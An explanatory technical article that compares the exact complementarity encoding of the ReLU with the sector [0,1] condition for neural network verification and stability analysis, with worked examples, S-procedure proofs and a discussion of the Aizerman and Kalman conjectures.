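# Two quadratic descriptions of the ReLU: the exact complementarity form and the sector [0,1] condition

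## What does it mean to describe a ReLU by quadratic constraints?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function y = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is one of the most common activation functions, the nonlinear steps in a neural network. Each neuron in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's input x, and its output is y = max(0, x). After the last layer, a final linear step produces the network's output, such as one score per class in an image classifier or a command to a motor. Everything in the network except the ReLUs is linear, up to added constants.

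To prove things about a ReLU network, researchers often replace the function y = max(0, x) with a few equations and inequalities, of degree at most two, that its input x and output y satisfy. One common replacement, the exact form, consists of y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, and only the ReLU satisfies all three. Another, the sector condition, is the single inequality y(y − x) ≤ 0, which many other functions also satisfy.

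### Proving a property for every input

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters each pixel by an amount too small to see. A search for such alterations can find a failure, but it cannot prove that none exist, because it tries only some of the infinitely many altered images. Verification aims to cover all of them. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) consider all images that differ from a given one by at most ε in every pixel. For each wrong class, they consider the worst-case margin, which is the largest amount by which that class's score can exceed the correct class's score over this set. If every such margin is negative, no alteration within that limit changes the answer.

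A negative upper bound on the margin is enough for this, and a set of numbers that lets anyone check such a bound is a certificate. For a network that controls a machine, the property is usually stability, which means that the machine settles back to rest from every starting state, or from every state in some region. This claim also covers infinitely many cases.

The ReLU makes these problems hard because its graph is not convex. A set is convex if the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the ReLU graph, but their midpoint (0, ½) does not, since max(0, 0) = 0. In convex optimisation every local optimum is global, so an algorithm that reaches a local optimum has finished. Without convexity, a local optimum may not be global. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) quotes the mathematician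 R. T. Rockafellar as saying that the great divide in optimisation is between convex and non-convex problems, not between linear and nonlinear ones.

A ReLU network can be verified by brute force. Once we fix whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, the network becomes linear up to constants, so we can check every combination of signs in turn. A hundred neurons give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Exact verifiers prune most of them, some very well, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues cited earlier exact methods that needed hours for a single image on a network of around 100 hidden neurons, as well as a new one that was far faster.

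### Removing the function and keeping the constraints

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, use a different approach, borrowed from control engineering. They keep the linear equations between layers but replace the activation functions with some constraints that each neuron's input and output are known to satisfy. The result is no longer a function, because one input may be compatible with many outputs. They then try to prove the property for everything the constraints allow.

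Such a proof is sound because the real network satisfies all the constraints, so any property that holds for every behaviour they allow also holds for the network. An unsafe network therefore can't be proved safe. However, the constraints may also allow behaviour that the real network never shows, and if some of it violates the property, the proof fails even when the network is safe.

Even for a single neuron, the choice of constraints determines which true statements can be proved. The output of a ReLU is never negative. Suppose we try to prove this using only the fact that y lies between 0 and x. That constraint allows x = −1 with y = −½, where the output is negative, so no amount of computation will complete the proof. If y ≥ 0 is among the constraints, the property follows immediately.

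A quadratic constraint here is an inequality, at most quadratic in a function's inputs and outputs, that holds at every point of the function's graph. (An equation counts as two inequalities.) Researchers in robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with imperfectly known systems, wrote these constraints in the inputs and outputs alone. Fazlyab and colleagues add the number 1 to that list. Products with 1 supply linear terms, so purely linear constraints such as y ≥ 0 also qualify.

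### The two descriptions side by side

| | Exact form | Sector condition |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0 | y(y − x) ≤ 0 |
| Meaning | y is the larger of 0 and x | y lies between 0 and x |
| Functions that satisfy it | the ReLU only | the ReLU, tanh, every linear gain y = kx with k from 0 to 1, and many more |

In the exact form, the equation y(y − x) = 0 holds only if y = 0 or y = x. The two linear inequalities, the sign constraints, require y to be at least as large as both 0 and x, so y is their maximum.

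The sector [0, 1] condition is a special case of a more general condition. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if (φ(x) − αx)(φ(x) − βx) ≤ 0 for every x, so its graph lies on or between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 and writing y = φ(x) gives y(y − x) ≤ 0. The ReLU's graph lies entirely on the boundary of this sector, following the line y = 0 for negative x and the line y = x for positive x.

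Since y(y − x) = 0 implies y(y − x) ≤ 0, anything that follows from the sector condition also follows from the exact form. The exact form adds the two sign constraints and the reverse inequality, y(y − x) ≥ 0. Neither description defines a convex set of input–output pairs, because the midpoint (0, ½) from above violates both although its two endpoints satisfy both. These methods are practical because the search for a proof is a convex problem.

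### Proof by weighted sum

Here is a small theorem with its complete proof. If y(x − y) ≥ 0, which is the sector condition with its sign turned round, then y² ≤ x², because

x² − y² = 2 · y(x − y) + (x − y)².

The first term on the right is non-negative by assumption, and the second is non-negative because it is a square. So the output of a neuron in the sector is never larger in size than its input. The number 2 is a multiplier, which is the weight on a constraint in the proof. Here it is the entire certificate, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets.

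To find the multiplier, we call it λ and require x² − y² − λy(x − y) to be non-negative for all x and y, without assuming any relation between them. This expression is quadratic, so it is non-negative everywhere exactly when its symmetric 2 × 2 coefficient matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The determinant of that matrix is −(λ − 2)²/4. For every λ except 2, the determinant is negative and the matrix therefore has a negative eigenvalue, so 2 is the only multiplier that works.

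A network with many neurons has many multipliers, and a computer has to search for them by solving a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The problem is convex even when the set of allowed input–output pairs is not, because the unknown multipliers enter the matrix linearly. A multiplier on an inequality must not be negative, since a negative one would reverse the inequality. A multiplier on an equation may have either sign, which is one reason y(y − x) = 0 gives a proof more freedom than y(y − x) ≤ 0.

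Control theorists call this kind of argument the S-procedure. If suitable weights exist, the conclusion follows. Boyd and colleagues state that a true conclusion always has such a proof if there is only one quadratic constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, or if every expression is linear (a classical result called Farkas' lemma). But a true conclusion may have no such proof when there are several quadratic constraints, and a network has at least one per neuron.

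A failed attempt can therefore mean that the network is unsafe, that the constraints allow too much, or that they are tight enough but no choice of weights proves safety. The solver's output does not distinguish these cases. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, note that even when a relaxation is built on the exact form, an upper bound that fails to certify safety does not show whether the network is unsafe or the bound is loose.

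### Where the two descriptions come from

The sector condition predates neural network verification by several decades. In the 1940s, A. I. Lur'e, V. N. Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied what are now called Lur'e systems, control systems that are linear except for one component. That component is typically the actuator, the motor or valve that carries out the controller's commands. Engineers seldom know an actuator's exact curve, and it may drift with wear, so it made sense to ask for absolute stability, meaning stability for every nonlinearity in a given sector. The looseness of the sector condition is useful here because one proof covers all of these nonlinearities.

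Lur'e used a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from rest that shrinks along every motion of the system. If the measure is quadratic, the requirement that it shrink is a quadratic inequality, and the task has the same form as the small theorem above. According to the history in Boyd and colleagues, Lur'e and his contemporaries solved the resulting conditions by hand, for systems with two or three state variables. In the early 1960s Yakubovich, Popov and Kalman turned these conditions into graphical tests such as the circle criterion, which worked for larger systems but did not extend usefully to more than one nonlinearity, and a neural network has one in every neuron. In the 1980s Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii recast the problem with several nonlinearities as a convex one that a computer could solve, and Nesterov and Nemirovskii then developed fast algorithms for problems of this type.

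Researchers later applied the method to neural networks in feedback loops. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, separate the activation functions from the linear part of the controller and bound each activation function by a sector. They remark that the sector over all inputs is often too coarse, and narrow it by restricting each neuron's input to an interval. This works for tanh but not for a ReLU centred at zero, because its output is 0 on one side and x on the other however short the interval is. Sector-type constraints remain in use, for example in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026).

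In network verification, the exact form goes back to Raghunathan and colleagues, who presented it as the key insight of their 2018 paper. They wrote the three constraints for every neuron, which turned the search for the worst-case margin into a problem with only linear and quadratic terms, and then relaxed that problem to an SDP. A year later, Fazlyab and colleagues adopted the constraints and used them in the S-procedure. They state them for any function max(αx, βx), which includes the leaky ReLU, where negative inputs are scaled down instead of set to zero. The form soon became standard enough that *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) covers it in a short appendix paragraph.

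The exact form's other name, the complementarity encoding, comes from older work in optimisation. The ReLU output y = max(0, x) is the non-negative number closest to x, so it solves an optimisation problem. The Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions for this problem use a multiplier μ for the constraint y ≥ 0 and require y − x = μ, μ ≥ 0 and μy = 0. Substituting y − x for μ gives the three constraints of the exact form. Two non-negative quantities are called complementary when at least one of them must be zero, as with y and y − x here. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses this to write a whole ReLU network as a linear complementarity problem, a type of problem already familiar in robotics from models of contact. In *An implicit representation for the analysis of piecewise affine discrete-time systems*, Broering Groff, Valmorbida and Gomes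 da Silva (2023) likewise drop the usual sector inequalities and work from the properties of the ramp function, the control-theory name for the ReLU.

Control theorists had tried the idea long before on saturation, the function that clips a signal to a fixed range. Saturation is closely related to the ReLU, since for a signal s, the expression 1 − max(0, s + 1) + max(0, s − 1) equals −s clipped to [−1, 1]. Primbs and Gianelli (2001), in *Kuhn-Tucker-based stability conditions for systems with saturation*, wrote saturation as a constrained optimisation problem, derived linear and quadratic constraints from its Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and used them in the S-procedure to prove stability.

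Five years later, Li, Heath and Lennox (2006), in *The stability analysis of systems with nonlinear feedback expressed by a quadratic program*, examined how much those ten constraints, which include the complementarity products, improve the stability analysis. They proved that if the Lyapunov function is quadratic in the system's state alone, the sector condition y(y − x) ≤ 0 can replace all ten without changing the final result. Here x is the signal entering the saturation and y is the signal leaving it. The more detailed description helps only when the Lyapunov function also depends on the saturated signal, and even then three constraints give the same result as all ten. In their numerical example, a predictive controller acting on an uncertain system, they proved stability for uncertainties up to 0.03 using the sector condition and the simpler Lyapunov function, and up to 0.19 using the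 three constraints and the richer one.

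## Which input–output pairs does each description admit?

A neuron's input x and output y form a point (x, y) in the plane. Each constraint corresponds to a region of the plane, and a description admits the points that lie in all of its regions. The lines y = 0 and y = x determine these regions and divide the plane into four wedges, two narrow ones on the left and right and two wide ones above and below.

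The sector condition y(y − x) ≤ 0 holds when y and y − x have opposite signs or one of them is zero. For positive x this means 0 ≤ y ≤ x, and for negative x it means x ≤ y ≤ 0. The condition therefore admits the two narrow wedges between the lines y = 0 and y = x. The wedges include their edges and meet at the origin.

The equation y(y − x) = 0 admits only the lines y = 0 and y = x, which are the edges of the double wedge. The sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x admit the region on or above both lines. The points that satisfy all three conditions are the left half of the horizontal line and the right half of the diagonal, which together form the ReLU graph. Fazlyab and colleagues similarly say that the equation gives the sector's boundary and the sign constraints prune it.

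Here are six points checked against every constraint:

| (x, y) | y(y − x) | y(y − x) ≤ 0 | y(y − x) = 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ x | On the ReLU graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0.5) | −0.25 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (−1, −0.5) | −0.25 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
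| (−1, −1) | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

All six points satisfy the sector condition, but only two are on the ReLU graph. The complementarity equation excludes the two points inside the wedges but still admits (1, 0) and (−1, −1), which lie on the wrong line for their input. Each of the four points off the graph violates exactly one sign constraint.

### The sector condition plus the signs is already exact

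Suppose a pair satisfies the sector condition and both sign constraints. The sign constraints make y and y − x non-negative, so y(y − x) ≥ 0. The sector condition requires y(y − x) ≤ 0. The product is therefore zero, so the pair satisfies the exact form and y = max(0, x).

In the picture, the ReLU graph is the top edge of the double wedge, and the sign constraints admit only points on or above that edge.

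The sector condition is looser than the exact form because it lacks the sign constraints. If those constraints are kept, replacing the equation y(x − y) = 0 with the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 admits no extra pairs. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, give y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(x − y) ≥ 0 as an exact description. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the equation for general networks but use the inequality when they analyse a single neuron. This equivalence concerns only the admitted pairs, and doesn't settle whether the equation can help a proof that adds constraints together but never multiplies them.

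### What the incomplete sets admit

Taking constraints away one at a time shows what each of them contributes.

| Constraints | Outputs for x = 1 | Outputs for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y(y − x) ≤ 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| y(y − x) = 0 | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 |
| y ≥ 0, y ≥ x | 1 or more | 0 or more |
| y(y − x) ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| y(y − x) ≤ 0, y ≥ x | 1 | −1 to 0 |
| y(y − x) = 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
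| y(y − x) = 0, y ≥ x | 1 | −1 or 0 |
| y(y − x) ≤ 0, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x | 1 | 0 |

Given the sector condition, each sign constraint restricts the output for only one sign of the input. Adding y ≥ 0 forces y = 0 for negative inputs but still admits the halved ReLU, y = ½ max(0, x). Adding y ≥ x forces y = x for positive inputs but still admits a leaky ReLU. Without either constraint, the double wedge contains every linear gain from 0 to 1, so a sector-based proof can only establish properties that hold for all of these gains.

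The equation alone admits exactly four continuous functions: the zero map y = 0, the identity y = x, the ReLU and the flipped ReLU y = min(0, x). A continuous function can switch between the lines y = 0 and y = x only at the origin, where they meet, which leaves two choices on each side. The equation also admits discontinuous functions, which can switch lines at any x, such as the function that returns x when |x| ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise.

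Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, call the equation a stronger property than the sector condition. It is stronger because it admits only two lines, a much smaller set than the double wedge, but it doesn't determine which line a pair lies on. In a proof in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the same group concludes from the equation only that each output is either 0 or equal to its input, and needs further constraints to narrow the possibilities to the ReLU and the flipped ReLU. No constant-free constraint can separate those two, but y ≥ 0 excludes the flipped ReLU.

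The sign constraints alone admit every input–output pair on or above the ReLU graph, including the graphs of y = |x| and the smooth function y = log(1 + eˣ). They bound the output below but not above, so a proof that uses only these constraints cannot show that a neuron's output stays below any fixed number, even when its input is bounded.

### Splitting the input into two non-negative parts

A change of variables makes all of this easier to see. Let a = y and b = y − x, so that x = a − b. The exact form becomes

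a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, ab = 0.

For a ReLU, a is the positive part of the input and b is the size of its negative part. An input of 3 gives a = 3 and b = 0, and an input of −2 gives a = 0 and b = 2.

In the (a, b) plane, the two slanted regions line up with the axes. The sector condition becomes ab ≤ 0, which admits the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. The equation admits both axes, and the sign constraints admit the upper-right quadrant. The ReLU graph becomes an L made of the two non-negative half-axes. This L is the intersection of the upper-right quadrant with the other two.

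The product ab also shows how far a pair is from the graph. The number 3 is 3 − 0, but it is also 5 − 2, and in general we can add the same amount t ≥ 0 to both parts without changing their difference. The output is then t above the correct value, and the product is

ab = t(t + |x|).

This is zero only when t = 0, so among all pairs that satisfy the sign constraints for a given x, only the one with the ReLU's output minimizes ab.

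The exact form is also called the complementarity encoding, after this relation between a and b. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* explains the idea with a standard example from mechanics. The floor can push on a robot's foot only when the gap between them is zero, so at least one of the force and the gap is always zero. The usual shorthand for the relation is 0 ≤ a ⊥ b ≥ 0.

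Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, replace x and y with a and b as the variables of the verification problem. Each sign constraint then only requires a variable to be non-negative, so they can use optimisation theory for non-negative variables. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) use the same split in *(DNN)^2*.

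### From one neuron to a layer

The sign constraints make an even larger difference when one condition covers a whole layer. Fazlyab and colleagues define a sector condition for vectors, which in the [0, 1] case requires only that the sum of yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) over the layer's neurons is at most zero. This is weaker than a separate condition for each neuron. For example, if one neuron has input 1 and output 2, and another has input 4 and output 2, their terms are 2 and −4. The sum is −2, so the condition holds, even though the first neuron's output is twice its input, which puts that input–output pair outside the double wedge.

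Completing the square gives the shape of the set that the summed condition admits:

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ/2)² ≤ Σ(xᵢ/2)².

For a fixed input vector x, the output vectors y that satisfy Σᵢ yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 form a ball centred at x/2. If we add the sign constraints yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every neuron, each term in the sum is non-negative. The sum can then be at most zero only if every term is zero, so the inequality and the sign constraints together admit only the ReLU's output.

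### Other activation functions

The same construction describes any function y = max(αx, βx) exactly, using the constraints y ≥ αx, y ≥ βx and (y − αx)(y − βx) = 0. For example, α = −1 and β = 1 give the absolute value.

The exact form works because each of these graphs follows two straight lines, so a product of two linear expressions is zero along it. No finite set of quadratic constraints can describe the tanh curve exactly, so in practice one must choose how much extra area to admit. Khalife and colleagues built nine quadratic constraints that fit closely around tanh for inputs between −20 and 20. They compared these with the usual pair, the sector condition and −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, on random tanh networks of 27 different shapes. With the usual pair, the computed output ranges were on average 39 to 95 per cent wider, depending on the shape.

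### When the range of the input is known

So far x could be any number. In verification the network's inputs are bounded, so each neuron's input is bounded too. Interval bound propagation is a cheap way to find such bounds: it computes the smallest and largest values of each weighted sum from the ranges of its terms. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a neuron receives x = 2z₁ − z₂ + c. The weighted part runs from −3 to 3, so the bias c decides the case:

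- With c = 4, x runs from 1 to 7. The neuron is always active, and y = x.
- With c = −4, x runs from −7 to −1. The neuron is always inactive, and y = 0.
- With c = 1, x runs from −2 to 4. The range contains both signs, and the neuron is unstable.

For an always-active neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the sector [0, 1] with [1, 1], whose condition, (y − x)² ≤ 0, admits only y = x. For an always-inactive neuron, they use [0, 0], which admits only y = 0. The sector description needs this replacement because the original condition still admits every output from 0 to x, even when x lies between 1 and 7. The exact form already gives the right output for each x, so bounds on x only limit which part of its graph applies.

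The bounds can still strengthen a certificate built on the exact form. For an always-active neuron, the constraint y ≥ x becomes y = x, and for an always-inactive one, y ≥ 0 becomes y = 0. The multiplier on that constraint may then have either sign, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. Khalife and colleagues delete the always-inactive neurons and replace the always-active ones with the identity, which also makes the SDP smaller.

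For an unstable neuron, the tightest sector is still [0, 1], because the ratio y/x is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. For tanh, a shorter input range does give a tighter sector, since y/x stays above 0.48 for x between −2 and 2 and above 0.76 for x between −1 and 1.

Bounds on x cut off the far ends of the double wedge. For the neuron with c = 1, they leave two triangles, one with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 4), and the other with corners (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, −2). Bounds on the output remove more. This neuron's output lies between 0 and 4, which Khalife and colleagues would write as the quadratic constraint y(4 − y) ≥ 0. This restores the missing constraint y ≥ 0 and reduces the left triangle to the correct line, y = 0. The right triangle remains because y ≥ x is still missing.

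The limit of [0, 1] applies to sectors centred at the origin. In control problems it is often natural to centre the sector at the neuron's resting point instead, which is (1, 1) when c = 1 and z₁ = z₂ = 0. Lines from that point to the rest of the graph have slopes between 1/3 and 1 over this range, so the sector [1/3, 1] is valid there. It admits outputs from 2 to 4 at x = 4, where the original double wedge admits 0 to 4, but it admits outputs from 0 to 2/3 at x = 0, where the original admits only 0.

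Bounds on the input also tighten the sign constraints, because they make it possible to add an upper limit on the output. Linear-programming verifiers use the straight line from (−2, 0) to (4, 4), the two ends of the graph, as this limit. Together with the sign constraints, the line encloses a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph over this range. At x = 0 the triangle admits outputs up to 4/3. It still overlaps the double wedge only on the ReLU graph, because every point of the triangle satisfies the sign constraints.

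The number of neurons that become linear depends on how tight the bounds are. Interval bounds are computed as if the neurons in a layer could vary independently, which can make a neuron look unstable when it is not. For example, suppose z lies between −1 and 1, and one neuron computes max(0, z) while another computes max(0, −z). Each output lies between 0 and 1, so a later neuron that adds them and subtracts 1.5 appears to have an input between −1.5 and 0.5. But the two outputs always add up to |z|, which is at most 1, so the true range is −1.5 to −0.5 and the later neuron is always inactive. To catch such cases, Khalife and colleagues compute bounds on combinations of outputs, layer by layer, which requires solving an additional SDP for each bound.

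## Why can the sector condition not tell a ReLU from a linear gain?

As we saw, the double wedge contains every linear gain y = kx with k from 0 to 1. The algebra takes one line:

y(y − x) = kx(kx − x) = −k(1 − k)x² ≤ 0 for 0 ≤ k ≤ 1.

A proof that uses only y(y − x) ≤ 0 to describe a neuron remains valid if we replace the ReLU with y = kx for any k from 0 to 1, so its conclusion must also hold for the network with that gain. If the property we want to prove fails for even one such gain, no such proof exists. A better solver or Lyapunov function won't help, because the property does not hold for everything in the sector, which is what the proof would have to show.

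The sector condition applies separately to each neuron at each moment, so the gain k may differ between neurons and vary in time. The condition admits only pairs of the form y = kx with k in [0,1]. If x is not zero, k is y/x, and if x is zero, y must be zero too. Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo (2022) note in *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* that a stability proof based on a sector covers every signal that stays inside the sector at each moment, whether or not a fixed function produces it.

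The ReLU is itself a varying gain k, equal to 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. The sector condition keeps the range of gains, [0,1], but drops the rule that ties the gain to the sign of the input. Dropping this rule matters only if the property in question depends on it.

### A network that is never negative

Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

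This output is never negative. To see whether the sector condition can prove it, give the first neuron the gain k₁ and the second the gain k₂. The network becomes

f(x) = k₁x + k₂(−x) = (k₁ − k₂)x.

At x = 1 the true output is 1, but the sector condition allows every output from −1 to 1. Setting k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1 gives f(1) = −1, so no sector proof exists.

The counterexample needs two different gains, because if both neurons shared one gain, f would be zero everywhere and the property would hold. In the real network, x = 1 switches the first neuron on and the second off, and the counterexample does the reverse. Adding the sign constraints y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 is enough to prove the property, since f = y₁ + y₂.

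### A stable loop that no sector proof can certify

The second example is a mass on a spring, with position p, velocity ṗ and acceleration p̈:

p̈ = −p − 0.4ṗ + 0.6·ReLU(ṗ).

The spring pulls the mass towards p = 0, and friction opposes its motion. A one-neuron controller pushes the mass forwards whenever it moves forwards, which counteracts the friction.

While the velocity keeps one sign, the equation is linear, p̈ + cṗ + p = 0. For negative velocity the ReLU outputs zero, so c = 0.4 and the motion loses energy. For positive velocity the ReLU contributes 0.6ṗ, so c = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the motion gains energy.

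Suppose the mass starts at rest at p = a. With ω = √(1 − c²/4), its velocity is

ṗ(t) = −(a/ω)·e^(−ct/2)·sin(ωt),

which next reaches zero at t = π/ω. The mass is then at rest on the other side, at p = −a·e^(−cπ/(2ω)). The half-turn has therefore multiplied the size of the swing by e^(−cπ/(2ω)). The two cases are:

- With negative velocity, c = 0.4 and ω = √0.96, so the factor is about 0.527.
- With positive velocity, c = −0.2 and ω = √0.99, so the factor is about 1.371.

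A mass released at p = 1 first moves backwards and stops at −0.527. It then moves forwards and stops at 0.527 × 1.371 ≈ 0.722. Each full cycle shrinks the swing to about 72 per cent of its previous size, so less than 4 per cent is left after ten cycles. The factor is the same for large and small swings, and a mass that starts in motion soon stops for a moment, so the loop is stable from every starting state.

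Now put a gain k in place of the ReLU. The equation becomes

p̈ = −p − (0.4 − 0.6k)ṗ,

and the damping 0.4 − 0.6k is negative for every k above 2/3. The swing then grows without limit. At k = 2/3 exactly, it neither grows nor shrinks.

| In the loop | Size of the swing after one full turn |
|---|---|
| Gain 0 | 0.28 |
| Gain 1/2 | 0.73 |
| Gain 2/3 | 1 |
| Gain 1 | 1.88 |
| ReLU | 0.72 |

The ReLU behaves much like a gain of 1/2, because it spends about half of each turn at gain 0 and half at gain 1. A sector proof would also have to cover a neuron that always has gain 1. The ReLU cannot stay at gain 1 here because the velocity keeps changing sign.

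We can measure how conservative the sector condition is by replacing the 0.6 with a controller strength g. The real loop is stable for g below 0.8, the point at which the forward half-turn adds exactly as much as the backward one removes. The sector condition can prove stability only for g below 0.4. The proof works there because p² + ṗ² changes at the rate −2(0.4 − gk)ṗ², which is never positive, however the gain k varies between 0 and 1. For g from 0.4 up to 0.8, the loop is stable but the sector condition cannot show it.

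### Properties that gains share with the ReLU

One could try to repair the sector condition by adding other familiar properties of the ReLU. *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn) lists six, and it is easy to check which of them a linear gain also has.

| Property | ReLU | Gain 0 | Gain 1 | Gain strictly between 0 and 1 |
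|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(y − x) ≤ 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Slope between any two points of the graph is from 0 to 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling x by a positive number scales y by the same number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| y(y − x) = 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| y ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| y ≥ x | yes | no | yes | no |

The first three rows do not rule out a constant gain. Stability tests for functions with limited slope often do better than the sector condition, but none can certify the oscillator, because y = x also has limited slope.

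Changing ≤ to = in the sector condition fixes neither example. The resulting complementarity equation allows only the gains 0 and 1, but the |x| example fails with 0 and 1 together, and the oscillator fails with 1 alone. Any proof has to use a sign constraint, but the right constraints don't guarantee that a certificate of a given form exists. The oscillator is a good test of whether one does.

### Gain zero and unstable machines

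In the oscillator, the problem was gains that are too high. A gain of 0 also causes problems, because it effectively switches the neuron off. Proskurnikov and colleagues conclude that when a sector starts at zero, a sector proof can succeed only if the linear part of the loop is stable without the nonlinear part.

This is a severe restriction for a neural network that has to stabilise something unstable. Take a machine with a single state s that runs away by itself, ṡ = s + u, where u is the controller's command. A network with two ReLUs can hold it:

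u = −2(ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)) = −2s,

which gives ṡ = −s. The controller is exactly linear and the loop is plainly stable. But the sector condition allows both neurons to have gain 0 at once, which leaves ṡ = s. In reality exactly one of the two is on whenever s is not zero.

Some controllers avoid the problem by design. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses a stability condition based only on sector bounds on the activation functions, and its training procedure repeatedly moves the controller back into the set that satisfies this condition. The controller also has a direct linear path from measurement to command, which can still stabilise the machine when every activation is zero. For activations in the sector [0, 1], the condition limits the search to controllers that would still work if any constant gains from 0 to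 1 replaced the activations.

The local sectors of Yin and colleagues also avoid this problem for tanh, because they exclude gain 0, but every local sector for a ReLU centred at zero includes it.

### Aizerman's conjecture

So far we have used an unstable constant gain only to rule out stability proofs. In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured that checking constant gains could also establish stability for a loop with one nonlinearity. He proposed that if the loop is stable for every constant gain in a sector, it is stable for every function in that sector.

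If the conjecture were true, engineers could use ordinary linear analysis instead of the unwieldy methods for nonlinear systems, as Drummond, Guiver and Turner explain in *Aizerman Conjectures for a class of multivariate positive systems*. Soviet researchers showed in the 1950s that it holds, under some assumptions, for systems with two state variables. Others found counterexamples to the general claim, and according to Proskurnikov and colleagues, it can fail once a system has three state variables.

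Those results are about continuous time. In discrete time, where the state changes in steps, two state variables are enough for a failure, and the ReLU itself provides one:

s(n+1) = −1.8s(n) + 1.3·ReLU(s(n)) − 0.9s(n−1).

With a constant gain k, the factor on s(n) is −(1.8 − 1.3k), which lies between −1.8 and −0.5. For every such k the solutions oscillate and shrink by about 5 per cent per step on average. Now run the loop with the ReLU, starting from the values 1 and 0:

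1, 0, −0.9, 1.62, 0, −1.458, 2.624, 0, …

The pattern repeats every three steps, multiplied by 1.62 each time, so after 30 steps it is more than 100 times larger. With any constant gain in the sector, it would have decayed to zero instead.

The reason is that each gain shrinks its own measure of size, and the measures disagree. For a constant gain k, the quantity

V = s(n)² + (1.8 − 1.3k)·s(n)s(n−1) + 0.9·s(n−1)²

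falls by exactly 10 per cent at every step. Consider the step that takes the loop from −0.9 to 1.62. The input is negative, so the ReLU has gain 0, and the measure for gain 0 duly falls, from 0.81 to 0.729. But the measure for gain 1 jumps from 0.81 to 2.62. At the next step the input is positive, the ReLU switches to gain 1, and it is this much larger number that shrinks by 10 per cent. A function in the sector can keep changing gain at moments that suit the growth, and no test of one gain at a time will reveal it.

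So testing only constant gains can give the wrong answer about stability in either direction. The oscillator is stable even though some constant gains in the sector would make it unstable, and this loop is unstable even though every constant gain in the sector would make it stable.

In 1957 R. E. Kalman proposed a more cautious version, which assumes that the slope of the function, and not only the ratio y/x, stays in the range of stable gains. This fails too. Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, give a systematic way to build functions that destabilise a discrete-time loop. One of their examples is

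s(n+1) = 1.8s(n) − φ(s(n)) − 0.81s(n−1),

which is stable for every constant gain from 0 up to 3.61. They construct a function φ whose slopes all lie between 0 and about 1.30284, and with it the loop can cycle for ever, repeating every seven steps. An existing stability test covers all functions with slopes up to about 1.30283. The two figures together locate the true limit almost exactly, at 36 per cent of what the constant gains suggest.

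### Gains that vary in time

A proof from the sector condition alone has to cover even more than Aizerman had in mind. He asked about fixed functions, whereas the sector condition also admits a gain that depends on the time or on anything else in the loop. Here is a case where the difference matters:

p̈ = −p − 0.2ṗ − 3y, with y between 0 and p.

This is again a mass on a spring, but now the neuron takes the position p as input and stiffens the spring. Any constant gain k gives a stable loop, since the friction never changes and the stiffness 1 + 3k is always positive. Any fixed function of p in the sector, including the ReLU, also gives a stable loop, because the spring stores a definite amount of energy at each position and friction reduces the total energy.

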